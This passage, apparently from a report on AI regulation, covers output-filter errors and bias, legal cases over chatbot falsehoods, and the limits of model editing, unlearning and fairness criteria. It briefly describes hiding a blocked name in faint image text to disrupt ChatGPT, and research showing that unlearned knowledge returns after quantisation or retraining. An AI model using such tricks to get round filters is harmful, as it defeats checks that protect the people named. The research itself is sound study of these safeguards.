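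As the model improves, a larger share of the filter's blocks are mistakes. If further training halves the number of unlawful outputs, the same filter blocks 2,375 unlawful outputs and 19,950 lawful ones, so nearly nine in ten blocks are mistakes. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They made a language model less toxic in several ways and asked people to rate outputs that Google's Perspective tool still scored as probably toxic. After the strongest measures, the raters judged most of those outputs harmless.

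The provider could raise the threshold, but the filter would then miss more unlawful outputs. The provider could also have people review the blocked answers. At a minute each, 24,650 answers would take about 410 hours. Such review may be practical for letters to job applicants, who can wait a day, but not for a live chat.

A second filter catches more but adds its own mistakes, and the two may flag largely different outputs. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two, partly because the models flagged different kinds of content. Among sentences that simpler filters had passed, about two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, while three-quarters of those from another model, MD-Judge,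 concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Whether a lawful answer reaches the user can therefore depend on which filter the provider bought.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, at least some models cannot be perfectly filtered by anything much weaker than the model itself.

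### Whose text the filters block

Filters can wrongly block some groups of people more often than others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Among tweets that the crowdworkers did not consider offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The toxicity classifier Perspective had a similar problem. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 95%.

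The crowdworkers' labels were part of the cause. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the ratings were "yes", compared with 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect. A classifier trained on the original labels learns the raters' misunderstandings, and a test that uses the same labels will not count them as errors. The true gap could therefore be larger than 46.3% versus 9.0%.

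*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. One was an output filter that generated ten continuations of a prompt and returned the one with the lowest toxicity score. People compared the results with the original model's text. All four methods did worse on prompts in African American English, where the models were especially likely to change the subject.

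Mentions of a group can also trigger a filter, because abusive comments in the filter's training data often name minorities. For one model that Welbl and colleagues trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective flagged contained the word "gay".

More recent systems still have these problems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted groups use among themselves without hostility. About 59% of the examples were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the tested set-ups did better, and both included extra instructions. The models did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

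These tests mostly use text that people wrote. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so it should not use reclaimed slurs even where members of the group could. If so, blocking those slurs in a chatbot's own remarks does little harm. But people also ask chatbots to translate, summarise or edit their own writing, and a filter that blocks the result because it contains a reclaimed slur denies them that service.

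Filters can also protect some groups less than others. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8.6% of the subtly hateful sentences in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The word list missed all of them in Arabic and Hindi. It also flagged few or none of the harmless sentences in those languages, so an auditor who counted only wrongly blocked sentences would have concluded that the list treated Arabic and Hindi speakers best.

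Comparing a filter's error rates across languages requires large samples. If a filter has the same 10% error rate in ten languages, and a tester tries 100 sentences in each, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 200 sentences per language to have a good chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest.

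### Differences that no single answer shows

Suppose an employer's system rejects 30% of applicants named Emily and 45% of equally qualified applicants named Fatima, and sends everyone it rejects the same letter. A filter that checks only the text of the letter must either block every copy or allow every copy, so it cannot detect that the system rejects applicants named Fatima at a higher rate.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes the same problem in chatbots that refuse to help one group more often than another. A model that judges each response for bias will rarely flag a courteous refusal. Even if it does, one response does not show whether other groups are refused as often. A more accurate judge, or several judges, would not solve this as long as each evaluates only one response at a time. Researchers often discard refusals before they measure bias, which removes the evidence of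 unequal treatment.

Detecting such differences requires a monitor that remembers earlier cases. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built one for the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. For any two inputs x and x′, a decision system D should satisfy:

if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then distance(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

Here ε is how close two cases must be to count as similar, and δ is how far apart their outcomes may be. The monitor stores every decision, compares each new case with similar earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the outcomes differ by more than δ. It also shows the earlier cases so a person can examine them. The researchers tested it on classifiers rather than chatbots, and each check took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

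A monitor that checks whether similar applicants get similar decisions can raise an alarm only after two similar cases have come up, by which time the first person may already have been rejected. It does not determine which of the two decisions was wrong. Somebody also has to define when two CVs are similar, which is much harder than comparing two rows of numbers. A monitor that compares rejection rates between groups needs only running totals for each group.

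Some questions cannot be answered from past decisions. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) notes that a requirement may concern things a system will never do. For example, to find out whether Fatima would have been invited if her name had been Emily, the employer has to submit her CV again under that name, as in a paired test.

An output filter is therefore more useful under China's national standard than under European equality law. The standard's testers judge each answer separately, so blocking openly discriminatory answers helps a model reach the 90% pass mark. Under European law, the filter doesn't help an employer whose system rejects Fatima because of her name.

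## Can a false statement about a named person be corrected or kept from returning?

A person whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal wants that statement to stop, whatever the system's overall error rate. A provider can usually stop a product from generating the statement in roughly the same words, at least for a while, but it can't yet reliably correct or delete the information inside the model. The crudest remedy, blocking the person's name, also affects everyone who shares that name. Courts and regulators disagree about how much the law requires.

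### Two complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure, presumably noyb's Austrian founder, Max Schrems. Besides requiring accuracy, the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected or erased. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could prevent the wrong date only by blocking all information about the man, which would violate the public's right to know about a public figure. Law professor Théodore Christakis recounts noyb's version of the reply in his discussion of the case for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

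noyb filed its second complaint in Norway in March 2025, about a much worse error. ChatGPT had generated the claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The answer gave his full name and mixed the invented crime with details that resembled his real life. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the complaint, according to Per Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026).

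By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. So the dispute is partly about whether a provider has done enough once the statement stops appearing.

### The Munich injunction

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) prohibited Google from repeating a series of false claims about two related publishing companies in its AI Overviews. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. When someone searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, one overview began by stating that the company was known for dubious business practices, then described subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered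 letters. The system had confused the publishers with other companies.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected it on that basis in 2018, because nobody could run a search engine if they had to check every page in advance. The Munich court held that an overview is Google's own statement, for three main reasons:

- The overview summarised and judged the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and ended with advice.
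- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers at all.
- The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for the rest.

The court added that people don't need AI Overviews to use the internet, and that Google, unlike the operator of an ordinary search engine, can check the overviews against their sources.

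At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to headlines, because many people read nothing else. The court also pointed out that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the law firm TCI Law, says that overviews now end with a small grey warning about mistakes, but that such an inconspicuous notice would probably not change the result.

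Google said in its first public response that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). This claim about statistical accuracy does not help a publisher whom one overview accuses of fraud.

Google had to prove that the statements that could damage the publishers' reputation were true, and complaints on customer review sites were not enough. But the publishers lost on the statement that they worked with a debt collector, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not disproved it.

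### What would have satisfied the court?

The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

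LG München I granted the injunction anyway. Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would generate them again. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, so Google now has a duty of result for these particular claims. The court did not decide whether a provider has to check an overview before anyone complains, because Google had already received a complaint.

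A claim checker that looked for support in the linked pages would probably have caught the invented connection to other companies. It would also have deleted many true claims, because Oumi found that the cited pages often do not fully support a correct overview. TCI Law considers a cruder solution, never generating anything negative about people or companies, but the system then couldn't help users who wanted to know whether an email was a scam.

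The injunction is provisional. Google announced an appeal in June, saying the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Other German courts are divided. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought users would understand the answers as summaries of other websites. That case involved different law and no false accusation. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* notes that a Hamburg court had already applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in 2025. The Federal Court of Justice may settle part of the question in an unfair competition appeal from Hamm.

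### Two American defamation cases

American defamation law generally requires fault, so a publisher who takes reasonable care is usually not liable for a false statement. A private person has to show at least negligence, and a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the link he gave it, and he soon established that the accusation was false. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge held that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact in these circumstances, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. The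 judge reasoned that if releasing a chatbot that makes mistakes were negligent in itself, no amount of care could protect a developer from liability.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. The decision is compatible with the Georgia ruling because the Georgia judge had evidence from both sides, whereas the Delaware judge had to decide only whether Starbuck's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

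Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and his source is the chatbot itself. The judge would not reject this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. That is understandable at this stage, but the chatbot's statements are weak evidence, because a model generates text about its own design in the same way as it generates text about Starbuck.

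Under a fault standard, a provider that ignores a specific complaint is in a much weaker position, because it can no longer argue that it could not have foreseen the error. Walters did not ask OpenAI for a correction before he sued.

### Does a model store personal data?

If a model contains personal data, people may be able to demand changes to the model itself. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models contain no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numbers that no longer refer to particular people. In its view, the rights to correction and erasure therefore apply to the system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position. Christakis welcomes the approach because it lets providers deal with complaints by filtering outputs, without constantly retraining their models.

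Critics answer that if a model outputs personal data, it must contain that data. Almost any model will give Donald Trump's birthday correctly when asked. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues also got GPT-2 to reproduce a private individual's name, email address and phone number from its training text.

The Hamburg regulator is right that a model has no entry for each person, but a model may still contain personal data, just as a compressed photograph can show a face without having an entry for the nose. In December 2024, the EDPB adopted an opinion that rejects the Hamburg thesis as a general rule. Regulators must decide case by case, and a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting such data out of it is insignificant.

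Whether the law treats a model as storing personal data matters less for hallucinations than it first appears. Nobody had written that the Norwegian man killed his children, so the accusation was not in the training text. The model probably combined his name with patterns from news reports about other crimes. Deleting his real name and home town from the model would not remove those patterns.

### Is an invented statement personal data?

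Meyerdierks and Jansen ask whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data in the first place. They think it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A story in which a neighbour turns out to be a vampire contains no information about the neighbour, whereas an answer in the style of a short biography is presented as information about the person.

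The main argument for counting false statements as personal data is that the GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, which would be pointless if only true information counted. European regulators said in 2007 guidance that information need not be true to be personal data. The counterargument is that a random string of words is not information about someone merely because it contains their name.

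The test of appearance seems a sensible way to separate the two, since it resembles the usual distinction between fiction and hallucination. It is harder to apply when text is shared outside its original context, as when a user asks for a crime story about a real teacher and posts it without saying where it came from. The teacher could still turn to defamation law or personality rights, as the Munich publishers did. The publishers could not rely on the GDPR, which protects only natural persons.

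### Retraining

The most thorough way to remove a document's influence is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. If the false statement came from a web page, this erases the source from the model. But no provider could afford to retrain for every complaint. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost around $60 million at $2 an hour.

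Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method that requires less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. This worked well for fairly simple image classifiers, but a large language model needs far more text than one small part would contain.

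*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs. Even perfect removal of a document doesn't guarantee suppression, because the model may generate the same content from what it learned elsewhere. Suppressing an output doesn't remove the information from the model, so a law that requires one may result in the other instead.

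The accusation against the Norwegian man had no source document to remove. Removing the true pages about him could make false statements more likely, since models tend to guess about people who rarely appear in their training data.

### Editing one fact

Model editing, the closest technical equivalent of correction, changes a few of the model's parameters to replace one fact with another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method called ROME. It treats one layer of the model as an approximate lookup table, a matrix W that turns a "key" k into a "value" v. The key represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value carries information about it, such as its location in Paris.

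To make the model place the tower in Rome, they first find its key, k*, by running the model on several sentences about it. They then search for a value, v*, that makes "Rome" the likely answer. Finally, they change the matrix:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C<sup>−1</sup>k*)<sup>T</sup> ÷ (k*<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k*)

C describes which keys typically occur in ordinary text, and the formula gives the change that disturbs those keys least. For the edited subject, W′k* is exactly v*. For any other key k, the value moves by a fraction s of the same change:

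s = (k*<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k) ÷ (k*<sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k*)

If s is zero, the edit does not affect the other subject. If s is 0.3, that subject receives 30% of the change. Two people with similar names may have similar keys, so a correction for one can alter what the model generates about the other.

In the original tests on GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in about 96% of reworded prompts. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many earlier evaluations had fed the model the correct words while it was answering. When models had to generate whole answers themselves, the average success rate of editing methods fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The methods largely failed after 1,000 edits in a row, and a large provider could easily receive more than 1,000 complaints.

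Edits also often fail to carry over to related facts. If an edit gives someone a new sibling, the model should also include that sibling when listing their parents' children. Cohen, Biran and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that editing methods often did not produce such changes. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so correcting the answer to "What was this man convicted of?" may not change the answer to "Which fathers have murdered their children?"

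The old fact may also still be recoverable. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited models to delete facts and then tried to recover those facts, partly by rewording the question. They succeeded up to 38% of the time when they allowed themselves several guesses.

Editing therefore corrects some answers but does not reliably correct the model. It is better suited to a wrong birthday than to a false accusation, because a wrong date can be replaced with the true one, while a person falsely described as a convict has no real conviction to substitute.

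### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain text. The simplest method reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. On its own, this quickly damages the model's other abilities, so developers usually also train the model on text they want to preserve.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test called *TOFU* around 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They trained models on all the authors, then tried to make the models forget some of them. Because the authors were fictional, the researchers could compare the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of the methods they tried came close to matching it without harming the model's other knowledge.

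Unlearning that appears to have worked can also be reversed. Companies often round a model's parameters to save memory, which is called quantisation. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and rounding to four bits raised this to 83%. These methods change the parameters only slightly, so rounding can undo the changes.

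Further training can also bring back knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. This restored the models' accuracy on other facts targeted for unlearning to 88% of its original level, even though those facts could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. Personal data that a provider had "unlearned" could therefore return after an unrelated update.

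*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) offers a more durable method. It trains a fresh or partly reset model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one, so that hidden knowledge is not passed on. In their experiments, the new model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on filtered data, and training it took 60% to 80% as much computation. This is an improvement for removing a whole subject, such as dangerous biology, but it still takes far too much computation to use for one person's complaint.

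Most unlearning methods that need little compute therefore only suppress the information. Anyone who calls this erasure under the GDPR should have to show that the information does not return when the model's weights are rounded, the model is retrained or the prompt is reworded.

### Blocking a name

The simplest remedy is to block the person's name with an output filter, which leaves the model unchanged. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off mid-sentence and displayed an error message instead of writing "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon fixed the problem.

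Other names stayed blocked for longer, including those of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had described Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose, and had falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. The blocks very probably followed complaints. They stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false statements, but also from making any true statement about either man, including that Hood had been the whistleblower.

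The filter could not tell people with the same name apart. Another Brian Hood could not ask ChatGPT to edit his CV, and a teacher with a Jonathan Turley in her class could not use it to sort a list of pupils. Users found that they could interrupt ChatGPT by hiding a blocked name in faint type in an image. A website owner could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from summarising a page. The block did not apply to the interface through which other companies used OpenAI's models, so their products could still generate the names.

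Name blocking suppresses information without correcting it, and it does more harm when more people share the name. A narrower filter would block only the false claim. Christakis describes systems that check for an approved removal request before they generate anything about a person, and expects future filters to remove only the inaccurate part. Such a filter would answer OpenAI's objection in the birthday case, because ChatGPT could leave out Schrems's date of birth and still describe his work.

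A narrow filter has to detect the claim in any wording, though, and "He killed his sons" and "he is serving a sentence for a double murder in his family" share hardly any words. It must also identify the person an answer is about, perhaps from their town or profession. The provider therefore has to keep a list of people and the false accusations against them, and that list is itself sensitive personal data.

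### Answering from search results

Retrieval seems to have ended the accusation against the Norwegian man, though nobody had corrected the model. It also has an advantage over editing the model: when a newspaper corrects an article, the next answer can reflect the change.

However, AI Overviews already use search, and the Munich publishers' problem arose because the system combined pages about different companies. Retrieval can correct an output, but it doesn't change the model, which may again answer from memory if search finds nothing or the user switches it off.

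A provider can reduce these risks by letting the system make statements about a person's health, sexual conduct or involvement in crime only when it has a source that clearly identifies that person. The system would then sometimes withhold true information about politicians and convicted fraudsters. The restriction seems justified for private individuals, because users seldom need such information about them from a chatbot.

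### Testing whether the statement is gone

After a complaint, a provider may enter the original question, see a harmless answer and close the case. One answer proves very little because outputs vary. By the 3/n rule, the provider would need 3,000 consecutive answers without the false statement to show with 95% confidence that it appears in fewer than one in a thousand answers. If 10,000 people asked about the person, up to ten could still see the statement.

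The test should include rewordings, follow-up questions, other languages, and the product with search switched off, and the provider should repeat it after each update. This is feasible for one complaint, and much of it can be automated. Such testing would be good evidence of reasonable effort in an American court, but under the Munich injunction Google could still have to pay if the statement came back once.

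## Can one model satisfy every definition of non-discrimination?

A statement about a person is false if it doesn't match the facts about that person, whereas discrimination usually shows only when someone compares how a system treats different people. There are several reasonable ways to make that comparison. If two groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified for a job, for example, no system can treat the groups equally by every measure. Discrimination law does not require every kind of equality at once, so this limit is less of a problem for the law than it may seem. With a general chatbot, it is often unclear what to compare.

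### Four definitions

Suppose an employer's system gives each applicant a score S between 0 and 1 and selects everyone above a cut-off for an interview. Write D = 1 if the system selects the applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant really is qualified, and G for the applicant's group, a or b. P(D = 1 | G = a) is then the share of group a that the system selects. Most of the criteria that researchers use are versions of these four:

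- Equal selection rates, or statistical parity: the system selects the same share of each group, so P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).
- Equal error rates: the system wrongly selects the same share of unqualified people in each group (the false positive rate, or FPR) and wrongly rejects the same share of qualified people (the miss rate, or FNR). Both P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G) and P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G) are the same for a and b.
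- Equal meaning of a score: among applicants with the same score, the same share of each group is qualified, so P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every s. The nearest equivalent for a yes/no decision is equal precision (PPV), the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
- Equal treatment of individuals who differ only in group: if x is everything else in the application, P(D = 1 | x, a) = P(D = 1 | x, b).

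*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a broader version of the last criterion, under which two applicants' chances of selection may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. The monitors that compare similar cases are based on the same principle.

### How the definitions match the law

Equal treatment of individuals is the closest match to the ban on direct discrimination. An employer who submits the same CV as Emily and as Fatima is testing it. The match is imperfect because a system can also react to other signs of group membership. If it marks down anyone who captained a women's football team, changing the name at the top of the CV will not reveal the problem. (Causal definitions, which some mitigation methods use, ask instead how the whole application would have looked if the person had belonged to another group.)

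Equal selection rates correspond loosely to the rules on indirect discrimination, or disparate impact. But unequal rates are only the start of a legal case, since the employer can still justify them. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that an American employer must give up a tool with a disparate impact if a less discriminatory one serves the same business purpose. Equal rates don't prove compliance either. A system could reject Fatima because of her name and select another Muslim applicant for an equally bad reason, and the selection rates would still be equal.

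The two legal rules can also conflict. If fewer women than men score above the cut-off, the employer could equalise the selection rates by lowering the cut-off for women. A man and a woman with the same score might then get different decisions because of their sex, which would normally be direct discrimination. The safer course is to look for a better test of ability that disadvantages fewer women.

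Equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group matter mostly as evidence under these rules, which have no obvious counterpart to either. For example, an employer will find it hard to justify a score that predicts good work among men but not among women.

### Why the definitions conflict

The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified before anyone makes a prediction. Suppose it is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and that the system has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both:

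| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. This does not come from a fault in the system. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that for any group with base rate p:

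FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. Out of N applicants, the system correctly selects pN × (1 − FNR). For each of these, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified applicants. Dividing the total number of unqualified applicants selected by the number who applied, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates have to differ too.

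The employer can remove one inequality only by creating another. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the system would have to select 160 of the group's unqualified members instead of 40. Precision in group B would fall to 50%, and a recruiter who noticed would have a reason to distrust the system's recommendations for that group. If the employer instead selected 350 people from each group, at least 150 qualified members of group A would not get interviews and at least 150 unqualified members of group B would, even if the employer knew exactly who was qualified.

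Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

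Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. They also require that qualified people get the same average score, y, in both groups, and that unqualified people get the same average score, x. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate. With the base rates from the example:

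0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the system gives every unqualified person 0 and every qualified person 1.

Equal selection rates also conflict with each of the other two group criteria when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives short proofs that any two of the three conflict. Suppose a system selects the same share T of the qualified and the same share F of the unqualified in both groups. Equal selection rates then require 0.5T + 0.5F = 0.2T + 0.8F, so T = F. Such a system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. A calibrated score also cannot give equal selection rates at every cut-off, because its average must be 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in the other.

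### When the conflict disappears

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. If they differ, a perfect predictor still has equal error rates and a score that means the same in both groups, but its selection rates differ by as much as the base rates. A yes/no system that never selects an unqualified applicant can also have equal precision and error rates, because the middle term of Chouldechova's formula is then zero.

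Otherwise, the size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 22% and 20%, and the same precision and miss rate as before, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and few people would call that unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a general limit for the conflict between selection rates and error rates. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in error rates must be at least:

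(difference in base rates) × (T − F)

If a system selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in each of two groups, the groups' selection rates differ by 18 percentage points when the base rates are 50% and 20%, but by only 1.2 points when they are 22% and 20%. This helps explain why *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) can cite a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that even approximately meeting their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions, but this requirement is loose if a regulator tolerates gaps of a few points. The regulator would also have to choose whether to measure gaps as differences or ratios. False positive rates of 0.1% and 0.4% differ by only 0.3 points, but one is four times the other by the ratio that *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses.

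The base rates may be wrong. If the employer defines "qualified" as rated highly by past managers, and those managers were prejudiced, the measured gap may be larger than the real one. A system could then satisfy several criteria when tested against those ratings while repeating the managers' mistakes.

The main theorem in *The Pokémon Theorem* applies even when base rates are equal. If two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of tests that compare group averages and still fail another such test, because a finite list can examine only some of the ways in which the groups may differ. But under the theorem, every difference between the groups counts as potential unfairness, including ones that no court would care about, such as the average length of a CV. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that designers should choose criteria to suit the setting, and suggest equal selection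 rates for hiring and equal error rates for criminal justice.

The conflict therefore rules out a law that requires equality by every measure, but an employer can still comply with existing equality law.

### What changes when the output is text

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair by even one of these criteria, because the criteria depend on things that a chatbot lacks.

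Definitions of non-discrimination that compare error rates need a correct answer for each case. That works for "qualified or not", but there is no false positive rate for a poem or a holiday plan. Even the share of outputs that depict each group may have no single correct value. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six leading models 30 times to invent a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of the population, so a model that generated women half of the time would match the population but heavily overrepresent women relative to actual chief executives.

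Zheng and colleagues prefer the population as the target, unless the user wants a realistic workforce. More data would not settle which target is right, and they argue that anyone who sets one should have to defend it. In a larger test of race, religion and sexual orientation, they replaced population shares with equal shares for every category. This changed between 13% and 40% of the verdicts on whether the outputs were close enough to the target, though the outputs were the same.

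A chatbot also has no fixed population of users. Anthis and colleagues rely here on *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021), which proves that any yes/no rule that doesn't give everyone the same answer will have very unequal selection rates in some population. For example, if 100 men have no career gaps and 100 women have gaps of more than a year, a rule that rejects anyone with a gap that long selects all of the men and none of the women. The proof needs a population built to make the rule fail, much as the diagonal argument about hallucination needs an invented world. It shows that nobody can certify a rule for every possible group of applicants, but it doesn't establish how unequal the results will be among next year's applicants.

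Lechner and colleagues also prove a limit on encodings that serve two purposes. Suppose a company encodes applicants' data so that an employer could use it to identify good nurses or good programmers perfectly. Unless the base rates are equal for both jobs, the encoding cannot guarantee equal error rates for every rule built on it, because an employer could use the nursing rule to hire programmers. This limit matters to a company that wants to make misuse impossible, but it does not affect an employer who uses a sensible rule for each job.

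The rest of the argument about multiple uses is practical. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor often needs to know a patient's. Anthis and colleagues consider it infeasible with current methods to change a model's parameters precisely enough that it uses such information in one task but not in another. But a model's computation depends on its whole input, including the instructions, so a model can treat the same fact differently in different tasks with the same parameters, though how reliably it does so has to be tested.

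Removing the information from the text is also hard, because language models can guess a writer's age, sex and location from ordinary posts, and deleting the clues damages the text. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, and deleting "Portugal" removes the explanation. A lender can avoid much of this problem by giving the model a short list of financial facts instead of a letter, though the model may still be able to guess the applicant's sex from some of those facts.

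### Fair parts, unfair whole

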